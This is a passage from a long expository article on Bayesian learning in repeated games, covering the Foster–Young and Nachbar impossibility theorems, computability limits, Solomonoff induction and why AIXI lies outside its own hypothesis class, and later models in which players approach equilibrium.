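Suppose both of her payoffs from Heads rise by the same amount w. The first plan gains (1 − δᵐ)w over its m rounds of Heads, while the second gains nothing over its m rounds of Tails. After that, either plan may involve Heads, so each gains between 0 and δᵐw. The first plan's value therefore rises relative to the second's by at least (1 − 2δᵐ)w. This is positive once δᵐ is below one half, which takes 7 rounds when δ is 0.9 and 69 when δ is 0.99. So if her other payoffs and the difference between her two payoffs from Heads stay fixed, the two plans have equal value for at most one level of the Heads payoffs. A draw from a continuous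 distribution hits that level with probability zero. There are only countably many finite histories, so the probability that the plans have equal value after at least one of them is also zero.

Foster and Young use the same steps to show that the players do not come close to equilibrium. When λ is small, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives each action at least some minimum probability in every round, because an opponent who was nearly certain of the next action could exploit it, as above. Players who stayed close to equilibrium would therefore have to randomize for m rounds in a row, and the probability of drawing payoffs that allow this is zero.

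### How small the uncertainty is, and how large the errors are

The proof works only if λ is small compared with 1 − δ, because the gain from exploiting one predictable move has to exceed the bound on expected payoffs. With the bounds above, λ must be below about 0.006 when δ is 0.9 and below about 0.0006 when δ is 0.99. These limits come from the method of proof, and the theorem may hold for larger values of λ.

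Players who care only about the present round make large forecast errors. If λ is 0.02, a win is worth between 0.99 and 1.01, and each player switches actions at a forecast between 0.495 and 0.505. If both players' forecasts were off by less than 0.495, each would be playing the best reply to the other's actual action, which is impossible when neither randomizes. So in every round, at least one forecast is off by 0.495 or more.

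For patient players, the proof gives no useful minimum size for forecast errors. It rules out forecasts that stay within ε of the truth, but Foster and Young take ε to be no more than λ/(m4ᵐeᵐ) to make the argument work. With δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.001, m must be at least 66, so ε is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁴. The theorem implies that errors above some fixed size recur in a share of rounds that does not shrink to zero, but it does not give that size. The working paper's abstract said that a serious misjudgment occurs in almost every round. The published abstract claims only that forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

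### Exact optimization

The theorem also needs players who never give up even a tiny gain. With λ = 0.02 again, suppose that each player tosses a fair coin in every round and is certain that the other does too. Both then forecast each other's probabilities perfectly forever. Each could usually do slightly better, given her own tastes, by always playing one side, but the gain is never more than 0.01 a round in a game where a win is worth about 1. Players who ignored such small gains could keep tossing coins and predict each other's probabilities correctly.

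Noguchi (2006), in *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, contrasts Foster and Young's result with Nachbar's theorem, which still holds when players optimize only approximately. The two coin-tossers do not contradict that theorem, because their beliefs violate its diversity condition. Foster and Young later designed players who optimize approximately, test hypotheses about each other, and stay close to equilibrium most of the time.

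Young (2007) notes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that the result can also fail if payoffs must come from a finite or countable set. Forecasting rules can then account for each possible payoff, and exact indifference no longer has probability zero. Young considers the players' ignorance of each other's payoffs a more important assumption than exact optimization. He sees little or no evidence that real people optimize exactly, but he thinks a player can hardly be expected to know more about an opponent's payoffs than the range they lie in.

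### The opponent or the population

John Harsanyi proposed in 1973 that a player who seems to randomize may be choosing for private reasons. In his account, small differences in taste decide each player's move, and the equilibrium probabilities describe how moves vary across possible opponents. This raises an objection to Foster and Young's standard of prediction, because a forecast of one half may be right about the population even if this particular opponent is certain to play Heads.

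A simplified version of matching pennies shows how far the two can differ. Each player gets a bonus for playing Heads, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, which the other player can't see. Both care only about the present round, and each knows how the other's moves depend on the bonus. In round one, each expects the other to play Heads with probability one half, and plays Heads if their own bonus is positive. Suppose both play Heads. Each then knows that the other's bonus is between 0 and 0.1. In round two, player 1 plays Heads if her bonus is above 0.0487, and player 2 if his is above 0.0512. Player 1 therefore expects him to play Heads with probability 0.488, and player 2 expects her to with probability 0.513. Given these forecasts, both players are best-responding.

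Each move roughly halves the range in which a player's bonus can lie. After ten rounds, each player knows the other's bonus to within about 0.0002, and their forecasts are within 0.0001 of the equilibrium probabilities for the game they are actually playing. But neither player ever randomizes, so every forecast is off by nearly one half. A player's moves are much like the binary digits of her bonus, and the digits so far don't help predict the next one, as with the fixed sequences of Lefts and Rights described earlier.

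According to Foster and Young, Jordan proved more generally that the posterior distributions of players with rational expectations converge to the set of Nash equilibria. Nyarko (1998), in *Bayesian learning and convergence to Nash equilibria without common priors*, does not require the players to start from the same prior, and reaches the weaker conclusion that any limit of their beliefs is either a Nash equilibrium or a subjective equilibrium, in which each player best-responds to beliefs that play never contradicts.

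Foster and Young reply that such beliefs are still far from correct for almost every actual opponent. This is true, but in the example player 2 errs only because he has no way to find out player 1's tastes, and no one else without that information could forecast her better. Nachbar thinks it is too strong to require players to predict the actual opponent in such cases. He would instead require them to learn to predict the rule that links an opponent's tastes to the opponent's play. Learning in this sense is compatible with Harsanyi's account.

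The players in the example could forecast so well only because each knew from the start the other's rule for turning a bonus into a move. Jordan's players know this too, since they are in equilibrium before the first round. The difficulty returns in Nachbar's *Bayesian learning in repeated games of incomplete information* (2001), which drops this assumption and proves a theorem like his original one, with private payoffs. For a large class of games, players' beliefs about each other's rules cannot be cautious, symmetric and consistent all at once. Foster and Young's result applies to almost any beliefs but concerns the actual opponent, while Nachbar's concerns the population but requires diverse beliefs.

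### What an outside observer would see

Someone who watched the players in the example without knowing their bonuses would see what look like flips of two nearly fair coins, and no test on the moves alone could show that the players were not randomizing. In other models, only the players' average behaviour may look like an equilibrium. Foster and Young point out that this can happen even when the players predict badly, as with fictitious play in matching pennies. Nash proposed in his doctoral thesis that an equilibrium could describe average behaviour. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, use Harsanyi's perturbed payoffs to define what it means for learning to converge to an equilibrium in which players randomize.

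### Learning without optimizing

Not knowing each other's payoffs can also keep players from equilibrium when they don't optimize or forecast. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies rules by which players continuously adjust their action probabilities. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule of this kind is sure to reach equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium. One of their proofs uses a game of Jordan's in which each of three players wants to differ from the next. If player 2 is playing 50:50, player 1 has to keep her probabilities fixed, because the current position is the equilibrium for some payoffs of players 2 and 3, and she can't tell whether those are their real payoffs. The same is true of each player in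 turn, so none of them corrects their own deviations, and the equilibrium is unstable. Foster and Young's players optimize and can use the whole history of play, whereas Hart and Mas-Colell's need not optimize and react only to the current probabilities. Foster and Young's players fail for almost every draw of payoffs near matching pennies, while Hart and Mas-Colell show only that each rule fails in some game. Their result also depends on the rules being deterministic, since they later found that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember a little of the past can reach equilibrium.

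Optimizing players would still have a reason not to follow such rules, as Schipper (2015) shows in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*. One of his examples is this game:

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Top** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Player 1: Bottom** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Top is always better for player 1, so the only equilibrium is Top and Right, where both earn 13. If her payoffs from Bottom were 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9, Bottom would always be better, and the only equilibrium would be Bottom and Left. Player 2's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule has him respond the same way to the same moves. Player 1 can therefore play as if she had the other payoffs, so that he ends up playing Left and she earns 15 instead of 13.

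## Players that are programs, and why AIXI lies outside its own hypothesis class

The largest natural set of strategies that satisfies Nachbar's diversity condition contains every strategy a computer program can carry out. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all mathematicians accept, a program with unlimited memory can calculate anything a definite method can. A player who allows for every program therefore allows for every opponent who follows a definite method. She can also learn to predict them all, because there are only countably many programs.

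### Beliefs that cover every program

Nachbar asked how such a player should act on her forecasts. Suppose that neither player has a weakly dominant action, that player 1 has no more actions than player 2, and that her belief gives some weight, divided however she likes, to every pure strategy a program can carry out. Proposition 4 of the 1996 paper states that if she is impatient enough, no program is a best response to her belief, or even a uniform ε-best response for small enough ε. The same is true for every discount factor δ in matching pennies and the other games where his theorem covers players of any patience. The payoffs and δ must be rational numbers so that a program can handle them exactly. Proposition 5 gives the same conclusion for impatient players when the programs can toss coins.

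The proof uses an "evil twin" of player 1, a program that runs her program and plays whatever she would regret most. Because the twin is a program, her belief lets her learn to predict it, even though her strategy is a mistake against it.

An optimizing player therefore uses a strategy that no program can carry out. If both players have such beliefs and the same number of actions, each is prepared for every program but faces an opponent who isn't using one, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem no longer guarantees that they will learn anything.

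### Why no program can hold such a belief

Nachbar traces the problem to the belief. He calls a belief computable if some program can print it as a list of probabilities and strategy programs, with every strategy that has positive weight appearing somewhere on the list. No such list covers all computable strategies. Suppose one did, and that it began with these four programs. The table gives player 2's moves when player 1 always plays Heads:

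| Program on the list | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Always Heads | **H** | H | H | H |
| 2. Alternate, starting with Tails | T | **H** | T | H |
| 3. Copy the last move, starting with Tails | T | H | **H** | H |
| 4. Always Tails | T | T | T | **T** |
| New strategy | T | T | T | H |

The new strategy plays, in round n, the opposite of what the n-th program would play after the same history. A program can carry it out by printing the list up to the n-th entry, running that entry and reversing its move. But the new strategy differs from the first program in round 1, from the second in round 2, and so on, so it isn't on the list. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936.

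A program can list all program texts, but many of them are not strategies, because after some histories they run forever without choosing a move. No program can separate these from the rest. If the new strategy worked from the full list, it would eventually reach its own entry. It would then have to run itself in order to play the opposite of its own move, and it would never finish.

A belief is equivalent to a single opposing strategy, so a player with an incomputable belief in effect faces an incomputable opponent. Nachbar finds it unsurprising that no program responds well to such an opponent.

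### What a program can do instead

If a player's belief is computable, a program can play a uniform ε-best response to it. After each history, the program updates the belief to sufficient precision and finds the best plan for a fixed number of rounds ahead. In matching pennies with δ = 0.9, ignoring everything after the next 73 rounds lowers the player's payoff by at most 20 × 0.9⁷³, or about 0.009. Those 73 rounds can go in about 10⁴⁴ ways, so the calculation is finite but infeasible.

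Such a belief must leave out some computable strategies, and Nachbar's theorem identifies some of them. Suppose each player gives weight to every strategy a finite automaton can carry out, and to no others. A program can list these strategies, so each player has a computable near-best response. But the strategies satisfy the theorem's diversity condition, so no finite automaton can carry out that response, and the other player's belief leaves it out.

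A player who is a program must leave out some strategies, and if she happened to leave out the right ones, she might be able to both optimize and predict. Nachbar notes the irony that the theory of rational learning would then work only for players of limited rationality. He doubts this would happen, because the strategies to leave out differ from game to game and include relabelled copies of strategies that remain, which are no harder to compute than the originals.

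### A known opponent with no computable best response

A program can be unable to optimize exactly even when it has nothing to learn. Nachbar and William Zame discussed such problems in *Non-Computable Strategies and Discounted Repeated Games* (1996). The following matching pennies example shows how they arise.

Player 1 wants to match, and she knows player 2's strategy exactly. In odd rounds he tosses a fair coin. He has also numbered all programs, and in each even round he runs one of them for one more step. Program n always gets its own number n as input. He returns to every program infinitely often, but doesn't start program n until round 2n − 1 is over. If program n stops in an even round and has printed the side that player 1 chose in round 2n − 1, he plays Heads in that even round. Otherwise he tosses the coin.

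Player 1 should play Heads in every even round, because she then wins whenever her opponent plays Heads for certain. Her choice in an odd round does not affect that round's expected payoff, but it may earn her a sure win later. To best-respond, she must play Heads in round 2n − 1 if program n prints Heads, and Tails if it prints Tails. If the program never stops, either choice is a best response.

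Suppose that a deterministic program S played a best response. One could then write a program that takes a number n, works out what S plays in round 2n − 1 if player 2 has shown only Heads so far, and prints the opposite side. This program always stops and has its own number, e. After an unbroken run of Heads, which has positive probability, S plays one side in round 2e − 1 and program e, given e, prints the other. Playing that other side would have been a sure win, so S isn't a best response.

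The missed win may be far in the future. If it comes 200 rounds later and δ is 0.9, it is worth less than a billionth of a win now. Programs can therefore come arbitrarily close to a best response here, but none can reach one, because no program can always distinguish a win that will come very late from one that will never come.

### Programs that read each other

Nachbar takes an older version of the problem from Ken Binmore. The players meet only once, and each is a procedure that takes a description of the other's procedure as input and chooses an action. Binmore looked for a procedure that responds optimally to every other one, but none exists in matching pennies. Whatever procedure player 1 uses, player 2 can use one that plays the side player 1 is less likely to choose, just as every forecasting rule has an opponent that defeats it.

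David Canning showed in 1992 that for many games one can restrict the set of procedures so that every procedure in it has a best reply that is also in it. But in a game with several equilibria, choosing the restriction amounts to choosing the equilibrium. Nachbar sees a parallel with his own result. His players start out ignorant of each other, but if they learn to predict, they end up with the knowledge that Binmore's players have at the start.

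### Solomonoff's predictor

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that gives weight to everything a program could produce. Take a universal computer U, which can run any program, and let ℓ(p) be the length of program p in bits. The probability that the data begin with the string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A program of 10 bits contributes 1/1024 to M, and one of 20 bits contributes about a millionth, so short programs dominate. The predicted probability of a next symbol is M of the string with that symbol added, divided by M of the string so far.

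Up to a constant factor, M is also a Bayesian mixture:

M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

The ν's are the hypotheses and the w's are their prior weights. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give 1/(i(i + 1)) as a possible weight for the i-th hypothesis. The weights are then 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1.

The hypothesis class consists of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Lower semicomputable means that a program can approach each probability from below, with no guarantee of how close the approximation is. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that the probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the sequence stops, as when a program prints 0101 and then calculates forever without printing more. Including such programs avoids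 the listing problem for a player who considers every program possible, because one program can list the whole class without separating the programs that keep producing output from those that don't. The class includes every computable probability distribution.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) explains why the predictor makes few mistakes on a computable sequence of 0s and 1s. If a program of 1,000 bits generates the sequence, M never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Each time the predictor favours the wrong symbol, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so M falls by at least half. The predictor can therefore make at most 1,000 such mistakes.

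In another sense the predictor learns slowly, because its uncertainty about the next symbol shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. However many 0s it has seen, there is a short program that prints 0 until some distant but easily described round, such as round 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and then prints 1. The data cannot rule out that program before that round.

Putnam's argument against Carnap shows that the predictor is not computable. Each symbol in Putnam's sequence is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. That probability is at most one half, so M of the first t symbols is at most 2⁻ᵗ. If the predictor were computable, a program could generate this sequence. If that program were, say, 500 bits long, M could never fall below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, which contradicts the bound of 2⁻⁵⁰¹ after 501 symbols.

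Leike shows that these forecasts are still limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right answer, though nobody can tell how close any estimate is.

### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, extends Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts. In each round t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) of a series of percepts if the agent takes a given series of actions. AIXI's belief is again a mixture:

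ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = the sum over i of wᵢ νᵢ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

The sum runs over every lower semicomputable environment in which percepts don't depend on later actions. With a horizon of m rounds, AIXI's action in round t is the aₜ that maximizes

Σ over eₜ, max over aₜ₊₁, Σ over eₜ₊₁, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

The formula is easiest to read from the end. In the last round, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, given everything that has happened. In each earlier round, it takes the action with the highest expected total reward from then on, assuming it will choose the same way in later rounds. Each sum averages over what the environment may do, and each maximum represents one of the agent's later choices. Discounting future rewards allows an infinite horizon.

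In matching pennies, AIXI's actions are Heads and Tails, and its percept consists of the other player's move and a reward of 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. AIXI is not given the rules, so it has to learn both the rules and how the opponent plays. If the true environment is in the hypothesis class, AIXI's estimate of the rewards its own policy will bring becomes accurate in the long run.

### Two AIXIs in one game

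Suppose two AIXIs, A and B, play each other. B's environment consists of the rules of the game and A's policy, and A's environment consists of the rules and B's policy. The guarantee of accurate prediction would apply to B only if A's policy were lower semicomputable.

Hutter's class contains some environments that no program can compute, but A can't be one of them, because A always makes a move. Suppose a program computes rising lower bounds that converge to the probabilities that an opponent plays Heads and Tails, and the bounds have so far reached 0.69 and 0.29. If the opponent is certain to play one or the other, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of Heads lies between 0.69 and 0.71. The lower bound on one move gives an upper bound on the other, and the gap between the bounds shrinks toward zero as the program runs. Every lower semicomputable environment that never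 stops is therefore computable.

AIXI chooses a single best action and breaks ties by a fixed rule, so two AIXI players, A and B, both move deterministically. If A's policy were lower semicomputable, a program could compute A's next move by waiting until its lower bound on the probability of one move passed one half. So if A's policy is incomputable, it is not lower semicomputable and lies outside B's hypothesis class. By the same argument, if B's policy is incomputable, it lies outside A's class.

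### Proving that AIXI is incomputable

A quick argument for incomputability is that if AIXI were computable, a computable environment could simulate it and penalize whatever it does. AIXI would learn to predict this environment and change its behaviour, which is a contradiction.

The flaw is that AIXI learns only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 0.5 a round as long as AIXI keeps to its policy, and would give 1 a round forever if AIXI ever departed from it. Suppose also that AIXI assigns this environment a weight of 0.01, and assigns 0.99 to one that gives the same 0.5 but would give 0 forever after any departure. As long as AIXI keeps to its policy, the two environments produce identical percepts, so their weights never change. The expected reward is 0.01 a round for departing and 0.5 for staying, so AIXI stays. All its forecasts of its actual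 rewards are correct, and no contradiction arises. Leike calls such a prior dogmatic.

Leike's proof avoids the problem with an environment that gives reward 0, the lowest possible, for as long as AIXI keeps to its policy. After any departure, it gives reward 1 in every later round. If AIXI's policy were computable, this environment would be too, and it would have some prior weight w. AIXI's percepts never contradict the environment, so the environment's weight never falls below w, and AIXI always expects at least w per round from departing. But AIXI learns to predict its own rewards, so the reward it expects from keeping to its policy tends to 0. Once that falls below w, AIXI must depart from its own policy, which is impossible. AIXI is therefore not computable, whichever universal computer is chosen.

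In matching pennies, though, an opponent can't give a reward of 1 forever. Leike's theorem shows that AIXI's policy as a whole is incomputable, but the part that matters in a particular game might still be computable.

Nachbar's Proposition 4 settles the question for an agent that knows the game. Suppose the agent knows that it is playing matching pennies, sees every move, and gives weight to every computable opponent. If its policy were computable, a program could simulate it and play the side that beats it in every round. The agent would learn to expect these moves. Because the players move simultaneously, the opponent's move in a round can't depend on the agent's action in that round. If this agent forecasts the move correctly, it therefore also knows what reward the other action would have earned, and can see its mistake.

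As in the proof of Nachbar's theorem for patient players, once the agent is nearly sure that it will keep losing for long enough, it expects to do better by tossing a coin than by following its policy. The policy is therefore not even close to optimal. If an optimal agent knows the game, its policy is incomputable, and two such agents lie outside each other's hypothesis classes.

### How far beyond computation AIXI lies

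Leike locates AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable. The lowest level, Δ₁, contains the computable problems, and Δ₂ contains the limit-computable ones. Problems in Δ₃ become limit-computable for a program that can consult a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given ordinary program ever stops.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
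|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | Limit-computable (Δ₂) | Computable (Δ₁) |
| Knows its environment, which is lower semicomputable | Δ₃, and for some environments not limit-computable | Limit-computable, and for some environments at least as hard as the halting problem |
| AIXI | Δ₃, never computable, and for some universal computers at least as hard as the halting problem | Limit-computable, and for some universal computers at least as hard as the halting problem |

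The exact versions are harder because of ties. A program that approximates the values of two actions more and more closely will eventually show which is larger if they differ, but no finite calculation will show that they are equal. Player 1 had this difficulty in matching pennies, where she could not tell a win that comes late from one that never comes.

If AIXI only has to come within a small ε of the optimal value, it becomes limit-computable, but it still lies outside its own hypothesis class. By Proposition 4, an agent that knows it is playing matching pennies and gives positive probability to every computable opponent has no computable uniform ε-best response when ε is small.

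The obvious way of enlarging the class to include AIXI fails, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) explain in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. Solomonoff's predictor has to work out the next symbol of every hypothesis without getting stuck on one that runs forever, and a halting oracle would let it do so. But the oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use the oracle, so the predictor's hypotheses still leave out any environment as powerful as the predictor. A stronger oracle would add hypotheses, but they would still leave out any environment as powerful as the new predictor. They avoid this problem with an oracle that may answer at random in some cases.

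### Losing the guarantee and predicting badly

An opponent outside the class may still be easy to predict. Leike's example is a coin whose probability of landing Heads is a number no program can calculate. Solomonoff's class doesn't contain this coin, but it contains coins whose biases are fractions arbitrarily close to the true bias. The share of rounds in which the predictor's forecasts are accurate tends to 1.

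Two AIXIs can also predict each other well if their play is simple enough. In a prisoner's dilemma whose rules they know, two agents that care only about the current round always defect, whatever they believe. Their policy is computable, so each is in the other's hypothesis class. Proposition 4 doesn't apply because defecting is a dominant action.

Leike describes another case, a game of matching pennies whose rules the players don't know. The players are a related type of agent, but the construction also works for AIXI. Player 1, who wants to match, repeats Heads, Heads, Tails, while player 2 always plays Heads, so player 1 wins two rounds in three. Player 2 could win every round by playing Tails, Tails, Heads. But each player has a dogmatic prior under which departing from this pattern would probably bring a reward of 0 forever, so both keep to it. Their forecasts of their own rewards become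 accurate, but their play never approaches an equilibrium.

This reassurance no longer holds if the agents know the rules. Suppose two AIXIs know they are playing matching pennies and care only about the current round. Each always plays whichever side it expects to do better, so, as with Foster and Young's players, at least one forecast is off by about one half in every round. If each agent were in the other's class, both agents' forecast errors would shrink to zero, so at least one agent must be outside the other's class.

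This argument fails for patient agents, because they may accept a likely loss now for later rewards. Nachbar's result shows only that such agents are not guaranteed to predict each other.

### When an agent's own actions come from outside its class

AIXI's incomputable policy does not prevent it from learning about a computable environment. The mixture ξ takes the agent's actions as given and predicts only the percepts, so the learning guarantee holds however the agent chooses its actions.

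This treats the agent as standing outside its world, like a person playing a video game. But a robot's actions come from the same physical world as its percepts, so one might want a single theory to explain both. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence of actions and percepts and uses the result to forecast each percept. Its hypotheses must now also account for its own actions, but no hypothesis in the class generated them, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

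In their simple test environment, the action is 0 or 1 and the percept is a reward equal to the action. They use a 2011 theorem of Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, for some sequences of actions, the forecast probability of the correct percept keeps dropping below a fixed number smaller than 1. The probability of the whole series of percepts, given the actions, tends to 0. Ordinary AIXI gives the same series a probability at least as large as the prior weight of the copying environment, however long the series becomes.

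Joint AIXI can fail here because hypotheses gain weight by predicting the actions well. Suppose one hypothesis assigns each action a probability of 0.5 and predicts that the percept always copies the action. A second hypothesis assigns 0.9 to the actual action, 0.8 to the correct percept, and the remaining 0.2 to the sequence stopping. In each round, the first hypothesis assigns the actual action and percept a joint probability of 0.5, and the second assigns them 0.72. After ten rounds, the second hypothesis's weight has grown by a factor of about 38 relative to the first.

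A third hypothesis that combined the rival's forecasts of actions with the first hypothesis's forecasts of percepts would beat both. If the rival is computable, the third hypothesis is too, so it is in the class. It may fall outside the class if the rival is only lower semicomputable, because separating the forecasts of actions from the rest means dividing one probability by another. A program that approximates two probabilities from below can't in general approximate their ratio from below.

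The failure disappears, at least for deterministic environments, if the predictor rescales its probabilities so that those of the possible next symbols add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the probability it gives the correct percept then tends to 1, whatever the actions. In the copying environment, the original predictor must therefore err by putting too much probability on the sequence stopping, not on the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter think the repair is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of the sequences that mislead it when it chooses its own actions.

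## Weaker requirements under which Bayesian players do learn

AIXI lies outside its own hypothesis class because its prior covers every program. Two players who only want to learn each other's play in a repeated game may need a prior that covers far less. Nachbar's theorem assumes that a player could learn any strategy in a diverse set, and that the same set contains her own near-best response. Foster and Young's theorem assumes that she never passes up even a tiny gain. Economists have dropped each of these assumptions, and some have dropped Bayes's rule too. The players in their models get close to a Nash equilibrium, but often only with very particular beliefs or after a very long time.

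### Learning only what an optimizing opponent would do

Norman, whose article appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2022, drops part of learnability. He uses this game:

| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Heads** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1: Tails** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If player 1 always plays Heads, her evil twin always plays Heads too, and both earn 0 forever. But an opponent who had learned her strategy could earn 2 a round by switching to Tails. This play has probability zero if both players optimize and learn, so Norman sees no reason to require player 1 to be able to learn it.

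Norman's alternative, *optimizing learnability*, considers one strategy from each player's set that is a uniform ε-best response to her belief. It requires each player to learn to predict the play that these two strategies produce together, whereas Nachbar required this for every pair of strategies in the sets. For the play of this one pair, Norman requires more accuracy than Nachbar did. From some round on, forecasts over any fixed number of rounds ahead must stay accurate, while Nachbar's later theorem allows errors in a vanishing share of rounds.

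Norman then proves that if the chosen strategies are within ε/2 of optimal and the players learn to predict the play they produce, play eventually comes within ε of the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. His measure of distance gives little weight to the far future. Two ways of playing that agree over the next nine rounds are at most 1/512 apart, however much they differ later.

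Whether diverse sets can meet the condition depends on the game. Let M* be the highest payoff player 1 can get by committing to an action, if player 2 gives his best reply and breaks ties against her. Nachbar's condition for patient players compared the minmax payoff m with what she could guarantee against any reply, not just his best one. Norman compares m with M* instead.

| Game | M* | m | M* below m |
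|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| Rock–paper–scissors | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes | 2 | 2/3 | No |
| Chicken variant | 10 | 5 | No |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | No |

Where M* is below m for both players, an opponent whom Norman calls an "evil genius" can hurt player 1 while serving his own interests. If the players are also impatient enough, diverse sets that contain near-best responses still cannot satisfy the new condition for their pure strategies. Norman proves this for patient players only if every near-optimal strategy in the sets gives each action positive probability after every history. The restriction to pure strategies matters because players who toss fair coins, and are certain from the start that the other does too, predict each other perfectly.

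### How far the priors must agree

Norman's theorem does not require the players to share a prior, but their priors have to fit together. Each player's prior must let that player learn the strategy that the other's prior makes nearly optimal. Because the beliefs need not cover the sets, the diversity condition no longer rules out assuming this fit from the start. In Norman's game, for example, each set could contain always Heads and always Tails, and each player could be certain that the other will play the part that earns them both 2. The sets are then diverse, each contains a best response, and the players predict each other perfectly, but they are just playing a Nash equilibrium that they expected from the start.

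Norman gives a better test, with beliefs that don't already contain the answer, for games in which both players want to choose the same action. Each player knows that the other's strategy depends on at most the last κ rounds, and has a uniform prior over all such strategies. Norman's proposition is that, for a large enough κ, these strategies include near-best responses whose play the players learn to predict.

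With two actions per player and κ = 5, the last five rounds can follow 4⁵ = 1,024 patterns. A uniform prior treats each pattern as a separate coin of unknown bias, so the forecasting rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) from the first section applies to each one.

The strategies in Norman's proof eventually repeat an action once the players have matched, and randomize after a mismatch. If the players randomize 50:50, they match after two rounds on average, and the chance of ten mismatches in a row is 1/1024. Suppose they match on Heads. Five rounds later the pattern is all Heads and stays that way, and once that pattern has come up 98 times, each player forecasts Heads with probability 0.99. Repeating Heads is then close to optimal.

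Nachbar's theorem still applies to these priors because they let a player learn every strategy in the set. An opponent with five rounds of memory could mismatch player 1 forever, and she would come to expect it, so no strategy in the set is nearly optimal after every history she thinks possible. Norman's formal definition requires such a strategy. His proposition can therefore hold only if the requirement is relaxed to near-optimal play along the path that the game actually takes, which is enough for convergence to equilibrium.

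The players must also know the limit on memory. Otherwise, two strategies that agree closely on every pattern so far could differ completely on longer patterns that have not yet appeared.

His other example comes from Alvaro Sandroni, who in 2000 studied games with one outcome that is best for both players. Sandroni's players believe in reciprocity, meaning each thinks that cooperating will make the other more cooperative. In the game above, cooperating means Heads for player 1 and Tails for player 2. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 has only a 1/4 chance of cooperating this round. Heads then has an expected payoff of 0.5 and Tails 0.75, so an impatient player would choose Tails.

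Now let δ be 0.9, and suppose she believes that once she cooperates, he will cooperate in every later round, and that until then he will cooperate with probability 1/4. Playing Heads at once is then worth 0.5 + 9 × 2 = 18.5, while waiting one round is worth 0.75 + 0.9 × 18.5 = 17.4. She therefore cooperates, and he does too if he has the same belief about her. Each soon becomes confident that the other will keep cooperating. She is right that he will cooperate in the second round, but wrong that this depends on what she did in the first, since he would have cooperated anyway.

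### Discarding a hypothesis when the data reject it

Matching pennies needs a different approach, and in 2003 Foster and Young proposed one that gives up Bayes's rule. Each player acts on a single hypothesis about the opponent and compares it with the opponent's recent play. If the two differ by too much, she replaces the hypothesis with a new one drawn at random. In the simplest version, a hypothesis assigns a fixed probability to each of the opponent's actions. A Bayesian can't switch hypotheses this way, because a strategy she initially gives zero probability keeps zero probability whatever she sees.

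The players also optimize only approximately, using a smoothed best response. One way to smooth is to add a small bonus for randomizing to each player's payoff, such as 0.01 times the entropy of her action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. In matching pennies this bonus is at most 0.007, so a player who maximizes the sum loses at most 0.007 a round. If player 1 cares only about the present round, she plays Heads half the time when she forecasts Heads with probability 0.5, 88 per cent of the time at a forecast of 0.505, and 98 per cent at 0.51. She can therefore randomize without the exact coincidence in her payoffs that Foster and Young's impossibility theorem rules out.

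Suppose two such players test their hypotheses over 5,000 rounds and reject any that differs from the observed frequency by more than 0.1. If player 1's hypothesis is 0.8, she always plays Heads, and player 2's data soon contradict any hypothesis that she randomizes. He then comes to expect Heads and plays Tails, which contradicts her hypothesis. The search ends only when both hypotheses lie within about 0.0005 of one half, so that both players choose Heads between 45 and 55 per cent of the time. If new hypotheses are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, about one pair in a million is this close to one half. When both hypotheses are this close, a player rejects hers by chance in less than one test in a trillion.

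The players therefore spend nearly all of the very long run close to equilibrium, but they may take billions of rounds to get there. More smoothing would shorten the search but make optimization less exact. The players also never settle permanently, because a false rejection will eventually make them search again. Norman (2015), in *Learning, hypothesis testing, and rational-expectations equilibrium*, summarizes Foster and Young's result as showing that the players spend almost all of the time approximating Nash equilibria of the repeated game.

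Nachbar's theorem does not apply to players who draw hypotheses at random. As Nachbar notes, a random forecasting rule is not equivalent to any belief, so a player who uses one is not a Bayesian in the standard sense.

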